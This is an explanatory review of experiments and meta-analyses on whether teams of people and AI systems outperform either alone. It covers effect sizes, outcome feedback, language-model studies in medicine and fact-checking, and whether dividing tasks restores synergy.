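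The researchers measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of -0.23 means the team is 2.3 points worse.

| Experiments | Effects | Team against better member | Team against person alone |
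|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | -0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better than person | 249 | -0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person better than AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member. Teams usually did at least as well as their weaker member, beating it by an average of 1.14. Results varied widely. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). The average difference between the team and its better member rose from -0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those published in 2023, and the figures for 2022 and 2023 were not significantly different from zero.

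Several earlier cautions apply here. The baseline is the average person rather than the best, and simulated AIs produced 65 of the 370 effects. Taking the larger score as the baseline makes the average effect slightly too low, but this can hardly explain a loss of -0.54 when the AI is better. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results but some in the augmentation results, so the 0.64 may be too high.

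#### Which member is better

The strongest predictor of synergy was which member did better alone. This is partly a result of the definitions. When the person is better, the person is the baseline for synergy, so any improvement from the AI's help counts. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed these experiments separately, comparing the team with the person alone and with its better member gave the same result, 0.39. When the AI is better, the team must outperform the AI, not just the person, to show synergy.

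The two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong fit this pattern. The team achieved synergy on the bird task, where people were better than the AI, but not on the hotel review task, where people were worse. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same on both tasks, so they can't explain the difference.

The overall pattern can arise without better judgment of the AI's advice, though better judgment may explain the result on birds. Suppose someone accepts the AI's advice in 40% of the cases where it is right and they are wrong, and keeps their own answer in 90% of the cases where they are right and it is wrong. In the 100-case example used earlier, where the AI alone scores 80 and the person 70, the team scores 77, a shortfall of 3 points. If the two scores are swapped, the team scores 82, a synergy of 2 points, although the person judges advice equally well in both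 cases. People who favour their own answers will tend to do well on this test when the AI is weaker than they are and badly when it is stronger.

#### Decisions and creative work

In creation tasks, people produced open-ended content such as text or images. The average synergy of 0.19 was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, people supply the ideas and an AI can do the routine production as well as they can or better. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision. The suggestion is plausible, but 34 effects is a small sample, and the researchers hoped that generative AI would provide a better test.

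### Feedback and learning

The experiments in the meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn when the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 of its papers. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (telling participants the correct answer after each case). Only ten studies included feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effects.

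| Average synergy | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | -0.17 | 0.12 |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its advice | -0.31 | 0.30 |

Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Someone who sees an explanation and then the correct answer can learn which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes. If people never see the answer, a convincing explanation may only make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

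The evidence that feedback matters in general is weak, since the data were only 2.4 times as likely if it matters as if it doesn't. For experiments with explanations the ratio was 21, which is strong evidence by the usual standards. But the positive average of 0.30 comes from just 24 effects, and its 95% range runs from -0.18 to 0.48. The two teams also seem to have classified the experiments differently, since Berger and colleagues count 172 effects with explanations and Vaccaro and colleagues count 142.

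None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the other known differences to their model one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change. They still describe the result as correlational and call for experiments that assign feedback at random.

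They also looked at three studies with data on individual cases. Participants learned to follow a better AI over time only if they had informative signals to go by. Learning to follow a better AI can close a team's shortfall against that AI, but synergy also requires learning when not to follow it. That is harder in jobs where people learn the correct answer late or never. A radiologist, for example, may not know for months whether a suspicious spot was cancer.

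### Experiments with language models

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, which covers only generative AI, again found no synergy on average: teams did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than their better member (-0.35). The second estimate, based on 54 experiments, is lower than the earlier meta-analysis's -0.23, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Without eight outlying experiments, the estimate is -0.20.

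For this analysis, AI agents screened 15,495 records, selected 420 papers and extracted the results. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and found no wrong figures in the extracted results it checked. The researchers themselves checked only small samples. The pooled results mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the averages are weak evidence about any one use.

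Three sets of experiments show in more detail what happens when people work with a language model. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people questioned a model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the public asked language models for medical advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

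| Task | People without the AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering difficult questions (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Naming a relevant medical condition (Bean and colleagues) | Just under 50% | 95% | Under 35% |
| Choosing a medical course of action (Bean and colleagues) | About 43% | 56% | Under 45% |
| Checking facts (Jain and colleagues) | 81% | 88% | 89% to 91% |

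The "just under 50%" figure is calculated from the published odds ratio. The people in the last row are groups of raters whose answers the researchers combined by majority vote.

#### Questioning a model

In a study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation with a GPT-3.5 model. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. That group reached 73% accuracy, which was not significantly below the model's 75%. The others reached 69%, which was significantly below the model's accuracy.

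The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 75% by asking the model each question once and then giving every participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had not. But the model did not always repeat its original answer. In 72 conversations, participants ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong, and in 20 of these the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Asking the same questions again could therefore have given the AI a different score.

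#### Seeking medical advice

Bean and colleagues gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models that much stronger ones have since replaced. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

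People using a language model named relevant conditions significantly less often than the control group did, so these teams did worse than either member alone. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action.

Participants lost the benefit of the model's knowledge at two points. First, they often gave the model too little information. The models' answers included a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when the prompt contained the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Second, participants chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than at random. The models' answers included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were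 correct, while participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct.

The first of these losses does not fit the reliance patterns, which apply when the AI would give the same advice with or without the person. Here the advice depended on how well the person described the problem. The score for the AI alone is also hard to achieve at home, because the models received complete scenarios written by doctors, which patients don't have. However, participants were describing an imaginary patient, and people might report their own symptoms more fully.

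Even doctors can do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone, and Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened. In one, AI help did not make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays. In the other, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one.

#### Checking an AI's facts

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from a realistic sample of Gemini's answers to users. An AI that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people, who were recruited online without a test of their fact-checking skills, averaged 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of the people who rated each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%.

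The AI also gave a confidence score for each sentence. The researchers had the AI judge the sentences on which it was confident and people judge the other 280. On those 280, the AI alone was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The combination scored 89.3%, significantly more than the AI alone.

The researchers chose the confidence threshold because it gave one of the highest scores on these same sentences. This slightly overstates the gain, for the same reason that the larger of two scores is too high. But the team also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds, so the gain does not depend on this particular threshold.

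Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people with the 280 sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning led people to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. That assistance raised the combined score to 91.3%, which implies that people judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly.

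As people got better at the task with practice, the search results stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Berger and colleagues' emphasis on learning may therefore need qualifying, because people who learn the task well may have less to gain from the AI.

### Whether a stronger AI makes synergy rarer

When an AI is more accurate, a person has fewer of its mistakes to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly change. Suppose a person corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the team is more accurate than the AI alone as long as the person wrongly changes fewer than 10% of its right answers. That limit falls to about 1.6% if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to about 0.3% if it is right 99% of the time. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes the same change in chess, where people once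 improved on the engines' moves but now have little chance to do so.

In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a language model beat both the model alone and people alone, but this result may have depended on gaps in the model's knowledge. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't. The evidence is indirect, since people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

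Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a theoretical reason to expect that the AI alone will eventually outperform the team. In their model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of the new information it contains minus the harm from using it badly. The paper focuses on *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what the person already knows. For example, a doctor sees a worrying blood test and suspects a disease, and an AI that has read the same test suspects it too. The doctor takes this as confirmation and counts the test twice.

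What happens as the AI improves depends on how much of its information the person already has:

- **Low overlap:** the team is best at first, and later the AI alone.
- **Medium overlap:** a weak AI makes the person worse, a better one produces synergy, and a very strong one does best alone.
- **High overlap:** the best choice goes directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

All three paths end with the AI working alone, but only because the person keeps making the same mistake. Someone who combined both sources perfectly would never do worse than the AI, however strong it became, and would do better whenever they knew something relevant that it did not. In the model, synergy with a strong AI therefore depends on how well people use it.

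In practice, people may also know too few of the answers that the AI gets wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how much human and AI errors can overlap if combining their judgments is to beat either alone. Current models did not meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompts meant to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

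Average synergy rose between 2020 and 2023, and the lower figure for generative AI could be chance, so the averages do not yet show synergy declining as AI improves. The experiments also used very different tasks, and they mostly involve models weaker than today's because peer review delays publication. A direct test would give the same people the same task with several AIs of different strength.

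### Whether a better process can restore it

Vaccaro and colleagues reply that the usual process is at fault. If the person and the AI both make the whole decision and the person has the last word, the person has to recognise the AI's mistakes case by case. A process that gives each member the parts it does better avoids much of this difficulty. Their 2024 meta-analysis contained only three experiments with such a division of labour:

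| Experiment | Division of labour | Person | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Therapists correct the features an AI uses to assess a patient, and the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Hemmer and colleagues (2023) | The AI classifies the images on which it expects to do better than a person, and people classify the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lai and colleagues (2022) | The AI summarises a post, and a person edits the summary | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

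The first two teams beat an AI that was better than the person, though teams usually lose to the AI in that situation. In the third, people wrote better summaries from scratch than by editing the AI's. Dividing the work doesn't help if the AI gets the part that people do better.

The 2026 analysis also found more synergy in experiments with a division of labour (p = 0.031). This result is tentative because the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two such results could appear by chance.

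The fact-checking experiment shows how dividing the work can succeed even when the AI is better overall. The AI's confidence scores identified a set of sentences on which people were better. The earlier meta-analysis also found synergy where the person was the better member. The method requires confidence scores that indicate when the AI is likely to be wrong, and people who do not find the same cases equally hard.

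It also takes people's time. The 280 sentences received an average of 5.5 ratings each, and people made about 25 ratings an hour, so the rating took about 61 hours. Without assistance, this corrected a net 30 sentences, or one for every two hours of work. With the search results, it corrected a net total of about 69, or a little over one an hour if people worked at the same speed. Each correction would probably take longer with a stronger AI, since fewer of the sentences sent to people would contain mistakes. That much time may be justified for a medical diagnosis but not for a film recommendation.

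Other studies suggest that mixing members can help on tasks with no single right answer. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of people and AI agents scored 88 on a creative search task, while groups of only Gemini 2.5 Flash or only GPT 5.1 scored about 65. Mixing the two models raised the score to 73, so some of the advantage comes from variety of any kind, but people added something that a second model did not.

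Adding members without organising them can make a team perform worse. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which teams analysed scientific data, with AI models playing the human participants. Larger teams sometimes did worse, and a shared memory and required approvals for some actions improved the results, most clearly in teams of three. These findings may not carry over to people. When Bean and colleagues also used simulated patients in place of real ones, the simulated patients did better, and their results poorly predicted those of real patients.

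An organisation can test a process on its own work. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro observes that organisations tend to overestimate their existing systems, and recommends randomised experiments that compare people, the AI and the two together. The experiments need to be repeated, because an update to the AI or a few months of practice can change which of the three does best.
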